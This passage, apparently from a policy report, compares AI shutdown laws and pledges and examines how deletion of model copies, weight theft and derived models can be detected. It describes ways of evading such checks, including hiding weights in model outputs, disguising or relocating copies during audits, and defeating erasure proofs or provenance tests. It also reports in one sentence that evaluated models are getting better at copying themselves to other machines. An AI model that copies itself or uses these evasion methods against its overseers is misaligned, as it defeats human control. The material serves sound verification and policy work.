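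The bill doesn't mention copies or derived models either. It requires a company to be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity", so the scope of the requirement depends on the word "of", as it depended on "controlled by" in California. "Of" could mean that the company made, owns or operates the technology. If it means "made", the company needs a switch even for copies that it has licensed to others or that have been stolen, but if it means "operates", the company needs one only for the copies it runs.

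It is unclear which computing counts towards the bill's $100 million threshold for fine-tuned versions. Suppose a customer spends $50,000 fine-tuning a model that needed $150 million of computing. The customer's version is a covered technology in its own right if the original training counts, but falls short by a factor of 2,000 if only the fine-tuning does. For a distilled model, CISA would have to decide whether the teacher model's training counts too.

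A licensee notified of an order would not have to stop its own copy unless it met the bill's tests for a covered company. A large reseller might meet them, and the department could then send it a separate order.

CISA could clear up much of this in its rule, but the bill doesn't specifically tell it to define a shutdown. Companies would also be free to ignore the agency's voluntary standards. Congress could avoid the uncertainty with a sentence specifying which processes must end, on whose machines, and whether training must also stop.

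### A stop button and a recall in European law

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deal with stopping AI. Article 14 concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps keep a power grid safe. Once the rules take effect, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

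This is close to the factory emergency stop, and the organisation using the system controls the button. If an employer stopped its recruitment software, other employers' versions and the underlying general-purpose model would keep running. The requirement for a safe state is more demanding than SB 1047's clause on infrastructure. Software that balances a power grid, for example, might have to hand over to human operators before stopping, whereas SB 1047 only required the developer to consider the risk of a blackout.

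Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine providers that do not comply.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models, so their exact meaning for models is uncertain. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available. A recall is a measure that aims to have a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled after customers have received it. If the same meaning applies to models, a recall comes closer than SB 1047's final wording to requiring a developer to pursue copies that other people hold. Because a recall only has to aim at this result, a provider could comply by making a serious attempt, even if some customers never responded. A provider of open-weight models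 might comply by contacting its known business users and asking hosting sites to remove the files.

The power applies only to the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from customers in Paris and continue selling it in New York. The Act also generally excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission can request measures to reduce a serious risk, which might cover a company's internal use of a model it already sells, but Article 93 doesn't mention halting a training run.

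### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Fortune called a kill switch. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds.

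The pledge is about whether to proceed, and it lets each company set its own thresholds. It doesn't require a company to be able to stop a running model within a certain time, and it has no provisions on licensees' copies or derived models. A company that crossed a threshold halfway through a training run would presumably have to stop the run, because continuing would be development. It is less clear what the company would owe the public if it discovered the danger a year after release. The pledge does include strong security for unreleased weights, which could prevent theft but would not shut down a copy that had already been stolen.

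### One model in seven places

Suppose a developer used $150 million of computing and 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and earns $2 billion a year from it. The model, or something made from it, exists in seven places:

- on the developer's own servers, where the public uses it through an interface;
- at a cloud company that runs the weights on its own machines and resells access;
- on the developer's servers again, in a version that a customer fine-tuned for $50,000 to screen job applicants in Europe;
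- on millions of phones, in a small version that the developer distilled;
- on a backup disk at another site;
- at a government agency that tests models for dangerous abilities;
- on a thief's rented server.

Each entry in the table applies once someone has validly triggered the law or pledge. "Kept" means the stored file may remain. The entry for Article 93 describes a recall and covers only use in the EU.

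| Place | SB 1047, April draft | SB 1047, final | AI Kill Switch Act | EU Article 14 | EU Article 93 | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Stops | Stops | Stops | Runs | Stops | Unclear |
| Cloud resale | Stops | Unclear | Unclear | Runs | Stops | Unclear |
| Customer's fine-tuned version | Stops | Unclear | Unclear | Stops | Unclear | Unclear |
| Distilled phone version | Unclear | Runs | Unclear | Runs | Unclear | Unclear |
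| Backup | Unclear | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Government evaluator's copy | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Stolen copy | Stops | Runs | Unclear | Runs | Runs | Runs |

SB 1047 was almost certainly meant to cover the customer's version, and the section-by-section summary describes a derivative as a copy or modified version. But the final definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and the customer spent $50,000. The developer might still have had to stop this version if the screening tool made it a copy "combined with other software".

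Even the broadest draft does not clearly cover the government's copy. The April definition covered machines held by "a person", which included non-governmental organisations but not public agencies. The copy would therefore have counted only if the developer had kept control of it, perhaps through the testing agreement. Under the federal bill, the agency's copy might count as technology "of" the developer, but the developer could hardly switch off a government computer. Legislators may accept this, since investigators might want a working copy after an incident. They should say so, because an agency that keeps running a dangerous model needs its own safeguards.

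The phone version is also a problem for the Commission, which might have to make a second request because the developer trained that version separately. Even then, a phone that could run the model offline might keep doing so until its owner installed an update.

A stop under Article 14 would halt only the recruitment tool, because the AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not a general-purpose chatbot. The employer could stop the tool without the developer's help, an ability that no other provision in the table gives a customer.

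### Wide wording and workable wording

The April draft of SB 1047 is the only text in the table that would clearly require someone to stop the stolen copy, and the only one that would clearly require something the developer can't do. The duty applied before training began, so a developer that read it literally could not honestly have started training a model that might be hazardous.

The final bill was much easier to obey, because a developer could list the servers it controlled, test the switch and show an auditor the results. But the bill did not cover a stolen copy, which might well be the most dangerous. A clever lawyer might also have argued that the duty excluded a cloud company's copy and a customer's version, although either could serve as many people as the developer's own interface.

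Legislators could try to avoid the dilemma with softer wording, such as requiring a developer to stop all copies "as far as practicable". A developer could always comply with that, but nobody would know in advance what compliance involved. One company might email its licensees and another might install remote cutoffs, and both could claim to have done what was practicable.

A better approach would be to give each known holder a duty it can perform. The developer would stop the copies on machines it runs, including customers' fine-tuned versions, and seal its backups. It could release weights to resellers, licensees and evaluators only under contracts requiring them to stop their copies within a stated time. Each of them would have to test its own switch. In the example, these duties would cover the interface, the cloud resale, the fine-tuned version and the backup, plus the evaluator's copy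 if the agency agreed to the terms. The developer could build a periodic licence check into the copies on phones, though some owners would get around it.

The stolen copy and any weights the developer had published would remain. A law that covers those copies has to place the duty on whoever owns the machine they are on.

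## Whether every copy of a model can be found and its deletion proved

An inspector can check whether one copy of a model has stopped by examining the server that was running it. The claim that no copy is running anywhere is much broader, because it covers every computer and storage device that might hold the weights, including ones the inspector doesn't know about. Finding no running copy on the servers inspected doesn't prove it unless the inspector also knows that the list of servers is complete.

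Researchers studying possible AI treaties face the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates checking what happened in the data centres a country or company has declared from checking that it has no others. The paper concentrates on projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly because chips are easier to account for than files.

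### The developer's own records

The cheapest method, and the weakest, is for the developer to keep an inventory and check it when a shutdown comes:

1. Engineers list every place that holds the weights, including checkpoints, backups, customers' fine-tuned versions and copies at cloud partners or evaluators.
2. They compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
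3. The storage system logs every occasion on which a person or program reads a file.
4. When an order arrives, staff work through the list, ending processes and deleting or sealing files.
5. They search the remaining storage for matching hashes and investigate any logged read that the list doesn't explain.

The list contains only the copies that somebody recorded, and if the weights were published, the developer has no list of who holds them. The hash search misses any copy that someone has compressed, fine-tuned or encrypted, because the file no longer matches. A log can show that an engineer's account read the weights, but not whether the engineer then copied them to a portable drive. An administrator with enough access might also be able to edit the log.

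If the developer encrypts every stored copy and keeps the key in a few secure devices, destroying the key makes all the encrypted copies useless, including forgotten backups. Staff then have to inventory a handful of keys instead of thousands of files. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve its weights, so the company could lock the key away instead of destroying it. Neither step would affect a copy that someone had saved decrypted.

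### When regulators ordered companies to delete models

US regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, laid the groundwork in its case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. In January 2021 the FTC imposed model deletion on Everalbum, a photo app that had kept users' pictures and videos after they deactivated their accounts.

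According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to "delete or destroy" any models or algorithms that it had developed even partly with the wrongly obtained data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed the deletion in its compliance report. Mintz says the report demonstrates that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but it is the company's own account, and nothing public suggests that the FTC searched Paravision's servers or backups. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, which should deter false reports, but an honest company can still overlook a copy.

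The FTC had used the remedy in three more settlements by January 2024, but the agency may now use it less. Law360 reports that Commissioner Mark Meador has called the deletion of data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", though he said all options were still available. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on the Everalbum arrangement in one respect, by requiring the department to verify a company's confirmation through an audit or other review.

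### What an inspection can find

An auditor can check the inventory against the company's server purchase records and a count of the servers in the building. The auditor can then examine the storage nodes, the servers that hold files. A large company has too many nodes to examine them all, so the auditor picks some at random.

Suppose a company has 10,000 storage nodes, and ten of them each hold a hidden copy of the model. An auditor inspects 500 nodes, or 5%, at random. The audit has a 95% chance of missing any given copy, so the chance of missing all ten is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The auditor therefore has a 40% chance of finding at least one copy. The chance of finding all ten is about 0.05¹⁰, or roughly one in ten trillion.

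| Nodes inspected | Chance of finding at least one copy | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | About one in ten trillion |
| 2,600 | 95% | About one in 700,000 |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | About one in 1,000 |
| 9,950 | Almost certain | 95% |

Detecting a breach and completing a shutdown are therefore different tasks. If the company left the copies where they were and the auditor drew a fresh sample of 500 every month, the chance of catching at least one within a year would be 99.8%. Few companies would accept that risk if the fine were large, so random inspection could deter cheating at fairly low cost. But random inspection is nearly useless for certifying that a dangerous model is gone, because the auditor would have to examine almost every node. Finding one hidden copy would justify a full search, but it would reveal little about where the others are.

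These figures assume the auditor recognises every copy on an inspected node. An encrypted copy looks like random data, and an engineer could split a model into pieces with innocuous names. If the auditor spotted only half the copies in the sample, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 40% to 22%. The company could also move a copy to a node the auditor had already checked, so the auditor would need to freeze transfers between nodes during the inspection.

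### Signed reports from the hardware

Attestation lets an inspector check a machine remotely. When the machine starts, its hardware measures the software it is loading and signs the result with a key that the inspector can trace to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this process on a server with AI chips. The main processor and the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations) each produce a report, and a GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed. The hardware then encrypts the weights and users' data as they travel between chips, so even the server's operator cannot read them.

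A developer could control where its model runs by encrypting the weights and giving the decryption key only to machines that had attested to running approved software. That software could block export of the weights and stop running on the developer's command. The hardware would produce a record for each machine that received the key, giving the developer a list of running copies that is harder to falsify than a spreadsheet.

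Running a model in this protected mode slows it modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports 4–8% lower throughput for language models on Nvidia's H100 chips, with a smaller loss for larger batches and longer inputs. A service that needed 100 chips would need between 104 and 109 to do the same work in this mode.

Security is a bigger problem. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that researchers have repeatedly broken protected modes of this kind, including Nvidia's, sometimes at low cost. Nvidia's system is not meant to resist advanced physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank protecting its data from a remote hacker, but in a shutdown check the suspect may own the machine and have months of unsupervised access to it.

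Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A report signed by one server is good evidence of what that server loaded when it started, but a server that never sends a report could be running anything. An inspector can therefore be fairly confident that the model is running on certain machines without knowing whether it is also running on others that don't report.

### Filling the memory to prove it is empty

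A device can prove that it has erased its memory by showing that the memory is now full of other data. An inspector sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, then asks for parts of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that can return any part on request must have overwritten whatever was there before. Cryptographers call this a proof of secure erasure.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the first memory-erasure protocol based on software alone to Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik in 2010. The inspector sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, and the device computes a checksum of that data. The last part of the data is the key for the checksum, so the device can't begin until everything has arrived. In 2011 Stefan Dziembowski, Tomasz Kazana and Daniel Wichs replaced the long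 message with a short seed from which the device calculates the data itself, but this calculation takes four times as long whenever the memory doubles. Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias found a faster calculation in 2014, but could prove the erasure of only a thirty-second of the memory.

All these protocols fail if the device can get help. A cheating device could keep its old contents and pass the inspector's questions to a second device that stored the random data. Until recently most designers simply assumed that nobody could communicate with the device during the test, which might mean jamming its radio or putting it in a metal cage. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, use time instead:

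1. The device fills its memory with data that the inspector sends or specifies.
2. The inspector asks for a randomly chosen block of that data and times the reply.
3. The inspector repeats this many times, rejecting the proof if any answer is wrong or arrives too late to have come from the device itself.

The number of questions determines how much unerased memory the device could hide. A device that had left a tenth of its memory untouched would have a 90% chance of answering each question, but it would answer 71 in a row only about once in 1,800 attempts. Gil-Pons and colleagues used 71 questions in their tests, which guaranteed that 90% of the memory had been erased, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of being fooled. Raising the guarantee to 99% would take hundreds of questions.

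They ran seven protocols on three small microcontrollers of the sort found in household gadgets. These are some of the results for erasing 8 kilobytes on the fastest of them, with the best-performing software for each protocol:

| Protocol | Share of memory erased | Safe against a distant helper? | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, 2010 | All, but without a formal proof | No | 23.2 seconds |
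| Dziembowski and colleagues, 2011 | All | No | 1.9 seconds |
| Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014 | 1/32 | No | 1.3 seconds |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lightest version | 90% | Yes | 7.2 seconds |

The eight-chip AI server that can barely hold a trillion-parameter model has over 100 million times as much memory as the test erased. Filling that memory with random data over a 10-gigabit link would take about 15 minutes, which is practical, but filling its disks could take a day or more. A 90% guarantee is also less reassuring at this scale, because the untouched tenth would be 113 gigabytes, enough for a model with 200 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Ten servers that each kept a different tenth could together preserve a terabyte.

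Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, which analyses how the technique would work on Nvidia's GB200 system, finds that the inspector has to wipe the whole system at once, because the operator could otherwise move the data from one disk or tray of processors to another. Timing the device's responses is a poor defence, since a helper device in the next rack can answer almost as quickly. Some memory also cannot be wiped, because it holds the drivers and keys that the system needs to work.

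Monfared and colleagues have tested a similar idea on a real AI chip. They filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's fast memory with random data and, at random moments, requested a calculation that needed all of it. If the data had moved to the server's ordinary memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. When they also loaded a language model with 72 billion parameters, some of the random data no longer fitted, and the delay revealed this. The test used little extra power and hardly slowed other work, but it occupied most of the chip's memory, which would be a serious drawback on a busy server but not on a chip that was supposed to be idle. The researchers did not measure how often the test would raise a false alarm or miss a violation.

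Even a perfect proof of erasure shows only that one device held no copy of the model when it was tested. The operator could reload the model from a backup an hour later, so the inspector would have to repeat the test or seal the machine.

### Accounting for what the chips computed

Compute accounting looks for work that nobody has declared, so it doesn't require the inspector to recognise a hidden file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out the basic method, which goes roughly like this:

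1. The data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips ran.
2. The inspector reruns parts of some jobs in another data centre that both sides trust, to check that the register is accurate.
3. The inspector works out how many chip-hours the verified jobs needed.
4. The inspector subtracts them from the chip-hours available and considers whether the remainder would be enough for a violation.

One of the formulas that Baker and colleagues propose for the third step divides the operations in the declared jobs by the number a chip could have performed in an hour. No chip reaches its theoretical peak in practice, so the inspector has to estimate what fraction of it the software achieved. Take a data centre with 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, over 30 days. The company declares 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and the inspector assumes that the chips ran at 50% of their peak:

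- 1,000 chips × 720 hours = 720,000 chip-hours available
- 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour × 0.5) = about 667,000 chip-hours accounted for
- 720,000 − 667,000 = 53,000 chip-hours left over

The remainder equals about 74 chips running all month. That is far too few to train a frontier model, so the method works well for the treaties it was designed for. But it is enough to run a hidden copy of a trillion-parameter model on nine servers. The gap may also be innocent, since an honest company whose software reached only 46% of the peak would leave the same one. Inspectors would accuse many honest companies if they treated every such gap as a violation, but they would miss a hidden copy of this size if they ignored them all.

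Better measurements could narrow the gap. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing each chip's power use with the pattern its declared job should produce, although a cheat might learn to imitate that pattern. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes devices on every data centre cable that compute hashes of all the data entering or leaving, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. A hidden copy would then have trouble sending its answers to anyone outside. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes combining such devices with other checks, including rerunning jobs and wiping memory.

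Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors could eventually overcome the technical obstacles, but say companies and states will probably be able to circumvent the chip-based checks until researchers make substantial progress.

A government willing to stop everything in a building can use a much simpler check, which is whether the chips are off. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires operators to turn off any chips whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify, and inspectors then keep confirming that the chips are off. Copies of a model may remain on the disks, but they cannot run on chips without power. Stopping one model while the rest of the data centre keeps working is harder to prove, because the inspector has to tell permitted calculations from forbidden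 ones.

### How well developers guard the weights

The methods described so far work only on machines the inspector can reach, and theft or leaks can put copies elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft, but leaks have happened. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2024 someone at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of one of its models, which a search for the original file's hash would not have found.

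The usual standard for weight security is a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it describes 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, the highest intended to withstand the most capable states (Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*). In 2026 the newsletter Attack Surface AI judged that frontier developers were broadly at level 3, which should disrupt criminal gangs and insiders but not attackers with greater resources (Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*). Developers publish too little about their defences for anyone to confirm this outside estimate.

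Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people that aimed to make level 5, the top level, possible for US laboratories within three years, or by mid-2028. Critics doubt that companies are doing enough in the meantime. AI Lab Watch objects that Anthropic's security standard made an exception for some insiders with access to systems that process the weights. It argues that many outside attackers could hack an insider, so a company vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those attackers.

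Developers may be able to catch some thefts in progress. An attacker who controls a server could hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers, a few bits at a time, by influencing which of several plausible words the model chooses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to check whether the model could legitimately have produced the answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an attacker could extract to under 0.5% of what it would otherwise have been, with a false-positive rate below 1%. At that rate, a theft that would have taken ten days would take more than five years.

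A false-positive rate of 1% is still a problem for a service that answers millions of requests a day. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this with a test that can run after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. The test is weaker against an attacker who leaks data slowly and knows the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. Some attacks that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of a word) escaped detection for at least 250 responses.

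At a leak rate of 0.03 bits per token, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens, while stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000, about the length of a long report. A developer that relies on encryption to make stray copies harmless therefore has to protect the key from this kind of leak even more carefully than the weights.

Official evaluations have found that advanced models can carry out many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other machines, and that they have been getting better at it. Like a stolen copy, a copy made this way would not appear in the developer's inventory.

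### Looking for machines that nobody declared

If a copy has left the known machines, investigators have to look for the computers that could be running it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments' ability to find undeclared AI data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail as sites get smaller. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100 chips, which draws 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one in the sample. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no unusual cooling outside, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of power.

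These figures are for sites that no one is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Placing them under the sea is possible in principle, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers this much harder than the alternatives, such as a disused mine, where technicians could at least reach the hardware.

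A thief needs only eight chips, a thousandth of the number a satellite can reliably find. Sales records help a little more. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 125,000 eight-chip servers. Many of those chips probably belong to ordinary small businesses, and investigators can't tell what a chip is running just by knowing who owns it.

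A stored copy is even harder to find, because a drive in a drawer uses no AI chips and no electricity. The best hope is that somebody who knows about it will report it. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes with rewards and protection. They also suggest that relevant employees regularly visit the inspectors in private, for equal lengths of time, so that their employer can't tell who reported something. Such programmes need no new technology and could begin quickly, but their success depends on how many people know about the copy and how loyal they are to whoever is hiding it. They would therefore work better against a company than against a thief acting alone.

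## Whether models derived from another can be identified

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to shut down a model because it can break into the control systems of power stations. A customer has already fine-tuned the model, renamed it and built a product on it. The product may be just as good at breaking into those systems, but a search for exact copies of the original won't find it. To shut down derived models as well, officials need a way to recognise them and a rule about which ones count.

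Some ways of deriving a model leave much more of the original behind than others. The table runs roughly from the most trace to the least. (Pruning means deleting some of a model's layers or units to make it smaller.)

| Kind of descendant | What survives of the original weights | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | All of them | A matching hash |
| Quantised copy | All of them, rounded | Comparing weights |
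| Fine-tune | All of them, slightly changed | Comparing weights or outputs |
| Merge | A blend with other models' weights | Comparing weights or outputs |
| Pruned model | Some layers or units | Matching the parts that remain |
| Distilled model | None | Comparing outputs |

### SB 1047's line

SB 1047 assigned responsibility for a derived model according to the computing power and money spent on fine-tuning it. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Whoever did the fine-tuning then took on a developer's duties, including the shutdown capability. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the original developer stayed responsible, according to thezvi's reading of the bill in *Guide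 to SB 1047*. The final wording was confusing on this point for fine-tunes costing under $10 million, but the intention was clear enough.

The bill's main threshold paired 10²⁶ operations with $100 million, or $1 million per 10²⁴ operations. At that price, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost $30 million, so the computing threshold would usually have been the decisive one. thezvi expected that cost to fall below $10 million by January 2027, when the dollar threshold would become decisive instead. From then on, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the dollar one.

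In a hypothetical case, two models are derived from one whose developer had removed its ability to write attack code. A criminal makes the first by fine-tuning the original to restore that ability, using 2 × 10²² operations at a cost of $20,000. A publisher makes the second, which is harmless, by training the original to translate novels, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of $40 million.

The criminal's version is below the cost threshold by a factor of 500 and below the computing threshold by a factor of 1,500. The original developer would therefore be responsible for it, even though the only copy might be on the criminal's own server, where the developer had no duty to stop it and no way to do so. The publisher's version would be a new covered model, subject to the full set of duties. A shutdown of the original would not have included it, even if the publisher had accidentally restored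 the attack code along with the French.

These results are easier to defend as a way of dividing safety work between developers. A company that spends $40 million on fine-tuning can afford an audit, and officials can check the amount against its invoices. A developer that releases a model should also expect people to modify it cheaply, and SB 1047 required the developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests allowed for that. But the cost of a modification is a poor guide to whether the resulting model is dangerous. It may not show how much the model has changed either, because the threshold, according to thezvi, applied to each developer's fine-tuning separately. If five companies modified a model in turn and spent $4 million each, the original developer would still be responsible for a model that had undergone $20 million of changes.

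SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace harmful actions to the model or derived model responsible. This would have helped investigators work out which derived model had caused the harm, but not how many others existed.

### Comparing the weights

An investigator with both models' weights can tell little from the distance between them alone. Earlier researchers found that some related models were further apart than some unrelated ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the raw distance with a statistical test of whether two models began from separate random weights.

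Their test uses the hidden units, the small calculators inside each layer of a model. If an engineer shuffles these units and moves their connections with them, the model behaves exactly as before, so their numbering is arbitrary. Unit 500 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 500 in a model that someone trained separately. In a fine-tuned version of the same model, it still does. The test works like this:

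1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the best overall set of pairs.
3. Measure how closely the pairs follow the original numbering.
4. Calculate the p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would match at least this well by chance.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same internal layout, which made 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the models, Llemma, was derived from Meta's Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. The researchers also linked Llama 2 to Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024.

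The investigator can choose the test's false-alarm rate. If the investigator accepts only p-values below one in a billion, an unrelated model has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrongly identified as derived from the other. This guarantee depends on ordinary training methods and on both models having the same layout.

This test is easy to cheat, though, because shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning destroys their numbering without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a tougher version that pairs the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of weights that feeds those units. A shuffle has to move both sets together, so in related models the two pairings still agree. This version separated all the related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.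 It can also compare models of different sizes. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, even though Meta had cut the number of hidden units in each layer from 14,336 to 8,192. However, this version has no mathematically proven false-alarm rate.

Neither version of the test can tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third. If the dangerous model is itself a fine-tune of a popular open-weight model, the test would link it to every other fine-tune of that model, including thousands that never learned the dangerous ability. The test would also miss distilled models that start from their own random weights, because it counts them as independent of their teachers. The investigator also needs the suspected model's weights, which a company selling a closed model would hand over only if the law required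 it.

### Testing a model from outside

Investigators who can only send questions to a model have to judge its origin from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random snippets of text to the suspect model and its possible parent, then counts how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models agree some of the time, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models. The suspect is classed as a descendant only if it agrees significantly more with the possible parent than with any control.

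In tests on two collections with over 600 models in total, the method found 80–90% of the descendants using 3,000 snippets per model, and 90–95% of the models it identified were descendants. Using more snippets helped it find more descendants but also made it mistake ordinary similarities for signs of descent more often. For example, two medical models might often agree because both have learned the same medicine.

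The reliability of the test depends heavily on which models serve as controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct identifications fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. A control that was secretly derived from the same parent causes the opposite error, a missed derivation, because it makes the suspect's resemblance to the parent look normal.

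Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes instead. Teachers catch cheats in the same way, since two pupils with the same odd wrong answers have probably copied. The researchers select 40 questions from a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The original model gets these 40 wrong consistently and confidently, and an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistakes. They ask the suspect model each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and count how many of the 160 answers repeat the original's mistakes. In a simpler demonstration, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B chose the same option as the original on 39 of 40 such questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10.

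Zhang and colleagues compared 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, including quantised, merged and fine-tuned versions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their test detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while four earlier methods, including that of Nikolić and colleagues, detected 7–19%. This gap somewhat exaggerates the new test's advantage, because the researchers prompted some models in a chat format and others with plain text, which greatly weakened the earlier methods. When every model received plain text, the best earlier method detected 81.6% and the new one 89.8%.

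The new test takes 38 seconds per suspected model and still worked when operators changed a model's instructions or settings. But the paper covers only models of at most 14 billion parameters and assumes that nobody is trying to fool the test. An operator who knew that the questions came from a public exam could train the model to answer them differently. The paper warns against using a score as the sole basis for enforcement.

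Developers can use a more rigorous method if they have kept a record of their training data and its order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model memorises text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The developer measures how well the suspect model predicts each training example and tests whether this correlates with the order of training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an independent model should not show this correlation. In a derived model the correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but over enough examples it is very strong evidence of derivation.

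In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower for all but six. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers had escaped detection only by damaging the models. One model still gave a p-value below one in 10,000 after further training on 2.3 trillion tokens. To get this result, the researchers had to run 256 million tokens through the model, which would cost $256 at a dollar per million tokens.

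Using this method, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a widely used version of Pythia had probably been trained on a different dataset from the one its developers named. Regulators who rely on developers' descriptions of a model's origins could therefore be misled by an honest error. The test requires the order of the training data, which only the developer knows in full and may not want to reveal. The researchers suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider could repeat the test.

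### Planted fingerprints

A developer can make its model's descendants easier to recognise by adding a fingerprint before release. In one method that Zhu and colleagues describe, the developer fine-tunes the model to memorise a secret random string. An investigator can later give a suspect model the start of the string and check whether it supplies the rest. If the rest is ten random letters and digits, an unrelated model would guess it about once in 3.7 quadrillion attempts, so false alarms are very unlikely.

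The bigger worry is that fingerprinting will miss some descendants. A developer can't plant a fingerprint in a model that people have already downloaded, and someone who learns the secret could train the model to give a different answer. A distilled student probably wouldn't inherit the fingerprint either, since nobody would ask the teacher for it during distillation. A related technique, watermarking, trains the model to leave a faint statistical pattern in everything it writes, but Kuditipudi and colleagues report that fine-tuning often destroys such patterns.

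Fingerprints would be most useful if, before releasing a model, developers planted several different ones and gave a regulator the secrets needed to check for them. A law could require this at little cost. It would help identify derived models when careless or honest companies had lost track of their origins, but would help much less against a thief who expected the check.

### Finding a distilled model's teacher

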